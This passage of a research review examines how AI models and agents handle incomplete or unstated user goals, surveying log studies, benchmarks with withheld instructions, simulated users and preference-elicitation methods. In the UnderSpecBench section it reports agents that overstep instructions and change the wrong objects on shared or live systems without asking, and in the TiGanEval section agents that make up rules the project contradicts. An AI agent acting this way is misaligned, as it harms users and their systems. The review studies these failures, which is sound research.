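The sessions end in April 2026, and newer agents have appeared since. From February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns per user message fell, but a growing share of them involved a rule the developer had stated. Misread intentions showed no reliable trend within either editor or command-line sessions. If later agents follow explicit instructions better, incomplete instructions will account for a larger share of the remaining breakdowns, even if users write the same way as before.

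### What a follow-up message can mean

Suppose the applicant reads the assistant's first draft and replies, "Make it shorter and less formal." Her reply has several possible explanations. She may have known about the 500-word limit and the tone she wanted but not mentioned them. She may have recognised the wrong tone only when she read it, or had no view about length or tone until the draft made her think about them. She may have just found this year's form, with its new limit. Or she may have asked for both in her first message, and the assistant ignored her.

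Counting iterations or corrections doesn't distinguish these cases. Someone reading the log can identify only the last one with confidence, by checking the first message. The others look the same in the log, so neither iteration nor pushback alone shows that the applicant had not yet formed a goal.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used keyword rules to look for nine features of a request, such as a budget, a location or a comparison, in 670 conversations from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public research dataset. Follow-up messages introduced a feature the user had not mentioned before in 19.4% of cases in the commercial collection and 21.2% in PRISM. According to Tannenbaum, a transcript alone can't show whether the user was disclosing something late, learning from the answer or changing a preference.

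Researchers can learn more by asking users while they work. Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had each do two tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models. Participants wrote notes, which the models had no access to, about why they sent their messages and what they thought of the answers.

Of all user messages, 57.0% extended or built on the earlier task, and only 2.9% retried or revised it. These figures don't conflict with Anthropic's 85.7%, which is the share of conversations with any refinement at all. But much of what looks like iteration may be people moving on to the next part of a task. Someone who asks for a travel plan and then for a packing list hasn't necessarily changed or discovered a goal.

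A lack of complaints was just as hard to interpret. The private notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, but the messages in the same conversations contained only 450. One participant preparing for a trip privately thought the assistant's checklist was generic and overlooked the conference they were attending, but in their next message they only asked for a structured breakdown. In an ordinary log, they would look like a satisfied user asking for more.

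The notes also suggest that people often know more than they type. A model rated how fully each message covered the reason its author had noted for sending it, and the average was 3.22 out of 5. When asked, users could write down what their messages left out, so much of it was probably unstated rather than tacit. However, writing a note may itself lead someone to form a clearer reason, and people can note only what they are aware of, so this method will find unstated goals more easily than tacit or unformed ones. The participants were mostly frequent AI users and had only ten minutes for each task.

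Jin and colleagues then asked three of the leading models of the time to infer the users' reasons from the conversations. The models' answers averaged 2.93 out of 5 for similarity to what the users had written. Most of the log studies used models of this kind to label messages. Such a model can check whether an agent broke a rule the developer had typed, but its labels for what a user meant are often guesses about something the user never wrote.

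## Tests that withhold part of the request

Researchers reading logs could only guess what a user wanted. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, avoids this problem because its designers write the goal themselves. They can hide part of it from the assistant and measure how much worse the assistant does.

### How the tests work

Most of these tests follow the same steps. The designers:

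1. take a task that comes with a complete instruction and a reliable way to check the result;
2. delete part of the instruction, or spread it over several messages;
3. give the complete instruction to a simulated user, which answers the assistant's questions;
4. check the result against the original goal, and compare the score with what the assistant gets from the complete instruction.

A test built around the applicant would start from a full brief: 500 words, a master's in public health, an emphasis on research, and no mention of her mother's illness. Suppose the assistant satisfied 90% of the brief when it saw all of it, 50% when it saw only a one-line request for a draft, and 75% when it saw that line and could ask questions. Withholding the details would have lowered the score by 40 points, and asking questions would have recovered 25 of them. The task is the same in all three conditions,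 so its difficulty can't explain the differences.

### Requests revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) studied what happens when a user reveals a complete request a little at a time. One task is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message. If the assistant answers before the user mentions the melting, it will get three hours instead of five.

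The researchers split 600 instructions this way, for tasks including code, database queries, maths and summaries. They ran each one ten times on 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Scores averaged 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

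The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse (the 90th percentile of their scores fell by 16%), but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models tended to give a complete answer early by filling the gaps with assumptions, then rely on that answer after the user had supplied the facts. Repeating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it got with complete instructions.

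The simulated user in this test knows the full request from the start and reveals it whether or not the assistant asks. The results therefore show how well assistants handle late information. This matters most for users with tacit or unformed goals, who can't avoid adding information late.

Newer coding agents seem to cope much better. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 recent models 61 programming tasks. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported faults between stages. All 12 completed more tasks when the requirements arrived in stages than when they all came at the start, including the strongest, GPT-6 Astra (68.9% against 59.0%).

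The kind of task probably matters as well as the age of the models. In one of Feng's tasks, the user first asks for a menu that adds connected shapes to a drawing, and only later for connectors that follow a shape when it is dragged. An agent can do the first part well without knowing about the second, but nobody can work out Jay's answer from the opening question. Each stage also gave the agent another work session, so some of the gain may come from the extra effort. Still, Brooks's advice to add to software a little at a time appears to suit these agents too.

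### Removing a goal, an input or a rule

Other tests delete information outright. In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues had a model break instructions into segments and sort them into four kinds: the goal, the constraints on how to reach it, the inputs to use, and background context. They then deleted one or two segments and ran agents on the remaining text to see whether the deletion mattered.

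Deleting part of a request sometimes leaves a complete request for something else, as when "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "Find all users". Pu and colleagues excluded such cases because the agent had done what the shortened instruction asked. But in practice, people often leave goals unstated in requests that seem complete. The applicant's request, for example, also seems complete without the word limit. The test therefore leaves out omissions that an assistant is especially unlikely to notice.

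The final collection has 285 shortened tasks. On 100 of them, which involve using a range of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 (since superseded) had completed every original task in at least one of three attempts, partly because the researchers kept only tasks that it and two other models could do. It completed 47% with the shortened instructions. This rose to 78% when it could question a simulated user who had the original instructions, recovering 31 of the 53 points lost. Opus 4.5 completed 91.7% of the tasks with missing background but only 36.7% of those with a missing constraint.

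Extra questions brought smaller gains. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When they told it that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and its progress rose by 25.6 points, so the additional 142 questions added about nine points.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared leaving information out of a request with making it vague. They wrote one complete and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks. In one task, the complete request asks for the number of lines in a file, the vague one asks for a suitable summary, and another names the file without saying what to do with it. They tested five models, each in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the information it receives. For each of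 the 20,160 runs, they recorded separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the user's rules.

| Version of the request | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Estimate for both, with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
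| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. For the last column, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth using the formula

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question in that run and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimate scores a run as F if the agent asked a question and as J if it didn't. This generously assumes that the agent learns everything the user left out from a single question.

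When the rules were left out, agents finished as often as they did with complete requests, but never within the rules. This is partly because the designers supplied tools that made it easy to break unstated rules. But the same thing can happen to users. If the applicant doesn't say to leave out her mother's illness, she may get a polished draft that describes it. The assistant doesn't notice that anything is missing, so it doesn't know to ask, which is why success rises only to 3.2% even under generous assumptions about questions.

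A missing goal did more harm than a vague one at first (12.5% against 25.0%), but less in the estimates (36.6% against 31.6%). Pu and colleagues noticed something similar when they replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file". Agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about these phrases, whereas deleting a detail completely could make them realise that something was missing. Asking for an "authentic" statement may therefore make the assistant less likely to ask the applicant about tone than if she had not mentioned it.

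### Guessing which object the user meant

An assistant that doesn't ask has to guess, and a bad guess by an agent with access to working systems can do serious damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 jobs in running and maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code. They worded each job in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how exactly it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran on small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) and didn't need permission for each step.

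When the instruction identified the object exactly, agents that acted did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. At the vaguest level, where a phrase like "the old one" could fit several objects, that fell to 8.6%, and agents that acted changed the wrong thing in 75.1% of runs. Agents were only slightly more cautious at this level, acting in 59.5% of runs compared with 70.9% when the instruction was exact. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake could affect a shared or live system (64.0%) as when it couldn't (65.5%).

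Ji and colleagues conclude that incomplete instructions mainly make agents guess rather than fail. In all five combinations of model and harness, the agent overstepped the user's instructions more often than it succeeded cleanly. It overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. But in three of the five combinations, the agent took no action in about half of the runs, often because it stopped to ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%.

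Agents asked more questions when the object was less certain, but they did not consistently ask more when the intended action was vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent with three possible branches can ask which one the user means, while a vague aim gives it nothing definite to ask about. Belkin described the same difficulty from the user's side.

The harness also affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in another. In Huang's tests, agents given incomplete requests asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in about 10% with the other three. A model may therefore notice that information is missing but rarely ask for it because the harness makes asking awkward.

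### Requests that people left incomplete themselves

Researchers may delete details that a real person would have included. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, avoided this by keeping 163 requests as people had written them to software projects. They compared each request with the fix that developers eventually made, and found that a request left an average of 4.5 important points unstated. For example, one person complained that a program removed spaces when importing TSV files, but didn't say that imports of a similar format, CSV, should keep working as before.

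Agents resolved 31.5% of these requests on average. Failure to work out an unwritten requirement was the main problem in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the model and harness. The people who wrote the requests may have thought some of these requirements too obvious to mention and never considered others. Some "requirements" may also have been one developer's choices that the person asking would have been happy to see made differently.

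### Requirements the user does not know

In TiGanEval (October 2026), Liu and colleagues made the user's ignorance part of the test. They distinguish the task's *true requirements*, R, from the *stated requirements*, R̃, which reflect the user's partial understanding of R. They also define the agent's *inferred requirements*, R̂, a working estimate of R that starts from the instruction and can change as the agent learns more.

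The agent succeeds only if its work meets every true requirement:

U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

Here x is the state of the project when the agent delivers its work. Each r is 1 if the work meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't, so their product is 0 if the work fails any requirement.

Suppose the checkout owner who asked for a module to retry payments has only two true requirements: the order must go through after a timeout (r₁), and the shop must charge the customer exactly once (r₂). The owner has thought only of the first. If the agent does only what the owner asked, the shop charges some customers twice, so r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0 and U = 0.

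The agent can learn about r₂ before delivery by reading the payment records, which lets it complete the order without taking the money again. It can also learn about r₂ after delivery, when the owner sees a double charge and sends a new instruction. Asking the owner wouldn't help, since the owner thinks the payments failed.

The benchmark has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, with five true requirements each. The opening instruction never covers more than two of the five, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. An agent can discover every missing requirement by reading the project's code or records or by running an experiment. GPT-5.6 Terra plays the user and is given only that user's understanding, the conversation so far and the latest problem the user has seen. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user says it doesn't know and suggests looking in the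 project.

The agent may deliver its work up to four times. After a failed delivery, the user notices one consequence, such as a double charge, and writes again. The table shows how often eight leading models met all five requirements. In the "literal" condition, the researchers told the agent to treat the instruction as the complete specification. In the "evidence" condition, they told it that the owner might be wrong or know only part of the situation, and that it should investigate.

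| Model | Literal, first delivery | Evidence, first delivery | Evidence, within four deliveries | Complete instruction, one delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
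| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

Even when the researchers told the models to investigate, their first deliveries succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than with a complete instruction. These models could do most of the tasks but usually didn't find out what the tasks required. Four smaller models almost always failed even with complete instructions, so we can learn little from their results about the effect of withholding part of the request.

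Prompting helped with individual requirements more than with whole tasks. Agents told to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first delivery than agents told to follow it literally. But the second group was also told not to infer anything, which users don't normally tell assistants, so the gain over ordinary behaviour may be smaller.

Feedback helped too, but agents often repaired only the case the user had reported. In one task, the user reports that a program failed to close a connection after reading data. The underlying rule is that the program must close the connection exactly once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent that fixes only the reported case will fail again on one of the others. The eight models had fixed 45% of reported problems by the next delivery, and 37% of them never passed. After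 the first delivery, no model resolved more than 17.6% of the remaining requirements before the user had reported a problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested three of the models in a plan mode, where the agent had to investigate and write a plan before it could change anything. The success rate stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

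In many failures, the agent had the relevant evidence. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from all twelve models. In 25, the agent made up a rule instead of using the one the project documented. In another 21, a test the agent had run showed the problem, but the agent did not act on it. Only ten runs failed mainly because the agent followed a mistaken belief of the user's that the records contradicted.

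These results don't show how often users are in the checkout owner's position, because the designers put the user in that position in every task. They also made sure the missing facts were somewhere in the project. The applicant's new set question is likewise available, on the course website, but some unseen requirements aren't written down anywhere.

### What the tests assume about users

A test that withholds information has to put it somewhere, and that choice determines which of the four gaps the test can represent.

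| Test | Where the missing information is | Gap it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | With the user, who reveals it piece by piece | Unstated goal |
| Pu and colleagues (LHAW) | With the user, who gives it when asked | Unstated goal |
| Huang and colleagues (AM-Bench) | With an imagined user, who would answer any question in full | Unstated goal |
| Ji and colleagues (UnderSpecBench) | With the designers, who fix one intended action | Unstated goal |
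| Zhou and colleagues (SWE-RPG) | In the developers' eventual fix | Unstated goal or unseen requirement |
| Liu and colleagues (TiGanEval) | In the project | Unseen requirement |

Most of these tests assume that the user has a complete goal that doesn't change, and two also assume that the user will supply any missing part when asked. They therefore assume an answer to the question of whether people know what they want and can say it. In Pu's test, asking questions recovered 31 of 53 lost points, but that result applies only to users who have a goal and haven't stated it. Even if the real applicant hadn't decided between research and running services, a simulated applicant built from her finished statement would answer "research" at once.

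Some newer designs relax part of the assumption. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details an agent can find in a user's history from those only the user can supply, so it can also count unnecessary questions. Liu's users lack some of the facts, but the task's requirements are fixed and don't depend on taste. Kim's simulated users discover their preferences as they go, although the researchers wrote those preferences beforehand.

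Simulated users can also answer questions when they shouldn't. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for users with different personas. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. All four runs failed, while the agent succeeded with the original request, which didn't prompt a question. A real person might have replied "whatever's the latest". The agents also often asked poor questions. Of the 609 they asked, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said.

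### Simulated users compared with real ones

Simulated users may also differ from people in how much they say and when. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, compared them with real users in the WildChat collection. They had models extract the task from each real conversation and divide it into parts, then gave simulated users the same tasks. In conversations of up to six user messages, real users revealed an average of 56% of the task in their first message. Ordinary assistant models told to act as users, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, revealed 70% to 77%.

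These simulated users also typically wrote at least 77 words for each part of the task, compared with 34 for real users. An assistant that does well with them may struggle with people, who write less and leave more for later. In Laban's snowball problem, the user reveals too little at first, opening with only one of five pieces. Neither is a good guide to how much information an assistant normally gets, which will vary with the task.

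Training a simulated user on real messages makes it sound more natural but can also make it wander off the task. Gul and colleagues trained one to sound natural and stay on task. They counted a conversation as usable if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, and at least one of three detectors classified it as real. By this standard, 46.2% of their model's conversations were usable, compared with 6.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 80.2% of real ones. All of these conversations were with chatbots, and people may behave differently when they hand work to an agent.

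Unrealistic simulated users can make an assistant's score too high or too low. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, which made assistants look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user could change an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

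Users in τ-bench receive instructions on what to ask for, even when they are real people. The benchmark can therefore test whether simulated users express a given goal the way real people do, but not whether real people would have had a definite goal of their own.

Gul's real users chose their own tasks, but the 56% has a related weakness. The researchers worked out each task from everything the user said in the conversation, and left out conversations with only one user message. If someone settled on a tone in their fourth message, after rejecting three drafts, the researchers counted that tone as part of the task from the beginning. They therefore counted it as something the user hadn't yet revealed, when the user may not yet have decided.

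## Methods for drawing out preferences

An assistant has to find out what a person wants, and that person has limited patience and may not have decided. Long before language models could hold a conversation, researchers worked on *preference elicitation*, which means finding out what someone wants through questions, examples or choices. Their methods require different things from users, so each suits some users better than others.

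### What a question is worth

Answering a question takes time and effort, so a question should improve the result enough to justify asking it. The usual measure is its *value of information*, which is how much better the expected result becomes if the assistant learns the answer before acting. M R and colleagues write it as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

where:

- h is the conversation so far;
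- a is the question the assistant is considering;
- o is the user's answer;
- y is a result the assistant could produce, and max_y means choosing the best one;
- U(y) is how much that result is worth to this user;
- E is an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and E_o is the average over possible answers.

Before asking the user a question, the assistant can compare the best result it can expect if it acts now with the best it can expect if it hears the answer and then chooses. It should ask if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

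Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a birthday dinner for her father. The assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to a quiet meal in a restaurant and 0.4 to a party at home. The right plan is worth 1 to her, the wrong one is worth 0.2, and answering a question costs her 0.1. If the assistant acts at once, it should plan the restaurant meal, which has an expected value of

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

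If it asks and she answers correctly, it will make the right plan either way, so the result is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 after the 0.1 penalty for asking. Before that penalty, the question adds 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, more than three times the penalty.

A more confident assistant has less reason to ask. If p is the probability that the more likely reading is correct, acting at once has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.8p, which exceeds the 0.9 expected from asking when p is above 0.875. An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore go ahead, although it will be wrong one time in ten.

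People also give wrong answers. If her answer is right with probability r, asking her and following the answer is worth 0.2 + 0.8r − 0.1, which is more than 0.68 only if r is above 0.725.

Now suppose she has no settled preference, although one dinner would turn out better on the night. She answers at random rather than admit this. Her answer is unrelated to which dinner would be better, so the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 and asking the question has no value. An assistant that realised her answer was random would still plan the restaurant meal and end up with 0.68 − 0.1 = 0.58. One that believed her would choose the better dinner only half the time and end up with 0.5.

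Asking is just as useless if the user is sincerely mistaken, as the checkout owner was. But *a* can stand for any way of getting information, including reading the payment records, which would have helped a lot in that case.

The formula has two weaknesses in practice. The assistant has to estimate the probabilities and values, and M R and colleagues note that it rarely knows in advance which missing detail matters most. The formula also treats U as fixed before the question. If the question prompts the daughter to think about her father and make up her mind, the formula leaves out that benefit.

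### Questions that pay off only together

The simplest policy is to keep asking the question with the highest value until none is worth asking. Boutilier (2002) shows how this can go wrong in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*. In his example, six outcomes are arranged in a circle, and a user loves two neighbouring ones and has little use for the other four. The system doesn't know which pair she loves. It can choose any neighbouring pair, from which she will get one outcome at random, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

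Choosing the right pair would be worth about 0.95. But suppose the system asks a single question and learns that she loves outcome 6. She might love 5 and 6 or 6 and 1, so choosing either pair is worth only about 0.73 on average, slightly less than the 0.75 from the safe outcome. Because no single answer would change the decision, a system that values each question separately asks nothing and chooses the safe outcome. Yet two or three accurate answers would identify the right pair, and each question subtracts 0.02 from the final value.

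An assistant could stop asking questions too early in the same way. Its draft might not change if it learned only that the applicant cares about her laboratory work, or only that she wants to stay in her home city. But the two answers together might point to a particular research group that she should write about.

Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole series of questions. He treats elicitation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for making decisions in steps when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's *utility function*, the value she puts on each outcome. At each step, the system either asks a question or makes its final decision. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each utility function she might have. Because it plans ahead, it can ask a question that is useless alone but makes a later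 one worthwhile.

Boutilier allows for wrong answers, but treats them as random errors about a fixed utility function. His main type of question is also hard to answer. The user must choose between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. Few applicants could compare a warm opening paragraph with a 70% chance of the best one and a 30% chance of the worst. The calculations were difficult too, and Boutilier reports that his approximate method often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

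### Letting a language model ask

Boutilier's system needed a complete list of possible outcomes and questions. A language model can make up questions in ordinary words as it goes. It can also choose among several kinds of question, which require different things of the applicant.

| Method | Example | What the applicant must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What should the committee remember about you?" | Put her goal into words |
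| Yes-or-no question | "Should the statement mention the clinic?" | Judge an option that the assistant names |
| Choice between examples | "Which of these two openings do you prefer?" | Recognise the better one |
| Example-critiquing | She reads several openings and says what she would change | Notice what is wrong and say how it should differ |

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested several of these methods with 388 people and GPT-4. The tasks were to find out which online articles people would like to read, when they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what they thought a valid email address looked like. None of these tasks has a single correct answer that a model could have learned in training.

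Participants spent up to five minutes giving information about their preferences. Some described them in a paragraph. Others answered open questions, answered yes-or-no questions, or judged examples, all of which GPT-4 wrote. In the articles task, two more groups judged existing articles instead. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgments from the information they had given.

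GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded getting useful information quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three tasks, although the bread task had too few participants for confidence in its result. Open questions worked especially well for articles. For email addresses, only the examples reliably improved on the predictions GPT-4 made with no information about the person.

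This pattern makes sense if people can easily describe their interests but rarely think about the punctuation in an email address until they see one. Participants also found yes-or-no questions and examples less demanding than writing a paragraph. However, each combination of task and method had only about 20 to 30 participants, so the differences between the three kinds of question are uncertain.

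Yes-or-no questions leave more of the work to the assistant. It has to think of the right things to ask about, and it may need several questions because a plain yes or no provides at most one bit of information. Li and colleagues let participants add to their answers, which helped. When asked about political articles, one person said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked reading such articles.

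In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, although the difference may have been due to chance. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Li and colleagues suggest that people may lack a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences, especially on technical subjects. This participant may also have known that ".edu" addresses exist but not thought of them while writing, as Bond's students forgot objectives that they later ticked.

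Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. People questioned by GPT-4 judged the new cases much as those who had written paragraphs did. But the check compared groups, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out, and writing about bread theft for five minutes might also change someone's opinion. In the version published in 2025, they report that the questions raised considerations participants had not anticipated, so the questions did more than record existing preferences.

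The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions but did not have it calculate the value of each one. Li and colleagues proposed adding an explicit measure of uncertainty, and *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines Boutilier's kind of probabilistic reasoning with language models.

### Reacting to concrete options

In *example-critiquing*, the system shows some options and the user says what she would change, such as "like this, but cheaper". The system then updates its record of her preferences and shows new options. She decides what to comment on, so she never has to answer questions about things she hasn't considered.

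The system still has to choose which options to show. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings (2006), in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, propose suggesting options that would become the best choice if the user had one more preference. In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight but doesn't say that she would also like to arrive by noon and leave from the small airport near her home. The two cheapest flights, at 200 and 250, both leave from the distant international airport, so seeing only these wouldn't prompt her to mention airports. She would dismiss a flight from the small airport that costs 900 and arrives in the evening, but one that costs 400 and arrives at noon might make her realise that she would pay more for the convenience.

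Forty students who were interested in finding a better flat, most of them undergraduates, tested two versions of the search tool. One version showed the six flats that best matched the student's stated preferences. The other showed the three best matches and three suggestions. Each student chose a flat with each version, then looked through all 100 flats and picked a favourite. The table shows how often the flat chosen with each version was that favourite.

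| Order of use | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with them | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without them | 72% | 67% |

Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points in the first group. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, since the second group did no better on its second try. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first tries, where accuracy was 72% with suggestions and 45% without. With about 20 students per group, chance could account for some of that gap.

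With suggestions, students stated an average of 5.8 preferences, compared with 4.8 without, and needed fewer rounds to choose a flat. Among students who missed their favourite on the first try, 83% of those who stated more preferences on the second try found it, compared with 45% of the rest. The suggestions seem to have worked as intended, by prompting students to mention things they cared about. But a student's "real" favourite was the flat they preferred after using both versions and reading all the listings. If students formed their preferences along the way, the suggestions may have helped shape the favourites that the researchers used to measure accuracy.

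Two other studies also support letting people react in their own way. Viappiani and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools*, found that people using example-critiquing made the right choice almost three times as often as those who filled in a form, with only slightly more effort. Chen and Pu (2006), in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, found that users made better decisions with less effort when they came up with their own criticisms than when the system proposed them. An assistant that offers the applicant buttons marked "shorter" and "more formal" should therefore also let her type something else.

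Flats are easier to criticise than essays because a dissatisfied student can point to a specific feature, such as the rent, the distance or the number of rooms. An applicant reading a draft of her essay may know only that it doesn't sound like her. She can still choose between drafts, but the assistant then has to work out what she likes about her choice, a problem Polanyi noted. In a case from Li and colleagues, someone who likes articles about tennis might want to follow the professionals or improve their own serve. More examples of what they like would help only if they showed which of the two it was.

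### Learning from what people do

An assistant can also learn from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a set of methods for inferring people's goals from what they do, usually by assuming that they act efficiently. But Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. For example, someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee doesn't show a watching robot where the spare coffee is.

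They therefore describe the situation as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ (theta), which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because the human and robot share the reward, the human benefits from teaching the robot about θ, and the robot benefits from learning it.

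In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

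The applicant might do something similar by pasting in an old letter, which shows how she writes even though it isn't part of the statement. The human in this game doesn't have to describe θ, so the model can represent some tacit goals as well as unstated ones. But the human must know θ well enough to act on it. Someone who hasn't decided between paperclips and staples might also make one of each, and the robot would conclude that she values them about equally.

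Later work kept the assumption that the human fully knows the reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used it to make larger games solvable, and also allowed for humans who don't act perfectly rationally.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped the assumption that people already know what they want. Their example is a robot helping someone organise a desk while she is still trying out layouts. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and the player has to balance trying new machines against returning to the best one so far. In their version, the human names a machine in each round, and the robot plays either that one or another. The human sees the payoff, which represents how much she likes the result, but the robot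 sees only which machines she names.

Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four machines and five kinds of learner. One kind nearly always chose the machine that had paid best so far. A robot trained to help this learner increased her winnings by about 2.1 payoffs over the 50 rounds. A robot that assumed she already knew the best machine and only occasionally chose wrongly reduced them by about 4. Four of the five kinds of learner did worse with the second robot than with no help.

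It performed so badly because a learner's early mistakes can reinforce themselves. If she likes the first machine and the robot keeps playing it, neither finds out that another would be better. Similarly, an assistant might take the applicant's acceptance of one polished draft as proof that she likes polish, and never show her a plainer one.

In another version of the game, the robot could play a machine itself or let the human choose. The trained robots first tried the machines so that the human could learn about them, then watched what she chose, and finally played what seemed to be her favourite. Robots trained to expect a human who already knew her preferences skipped the first stage. An assistant might similarly show the applicant three very different openings before treating any of her choices as a preference.

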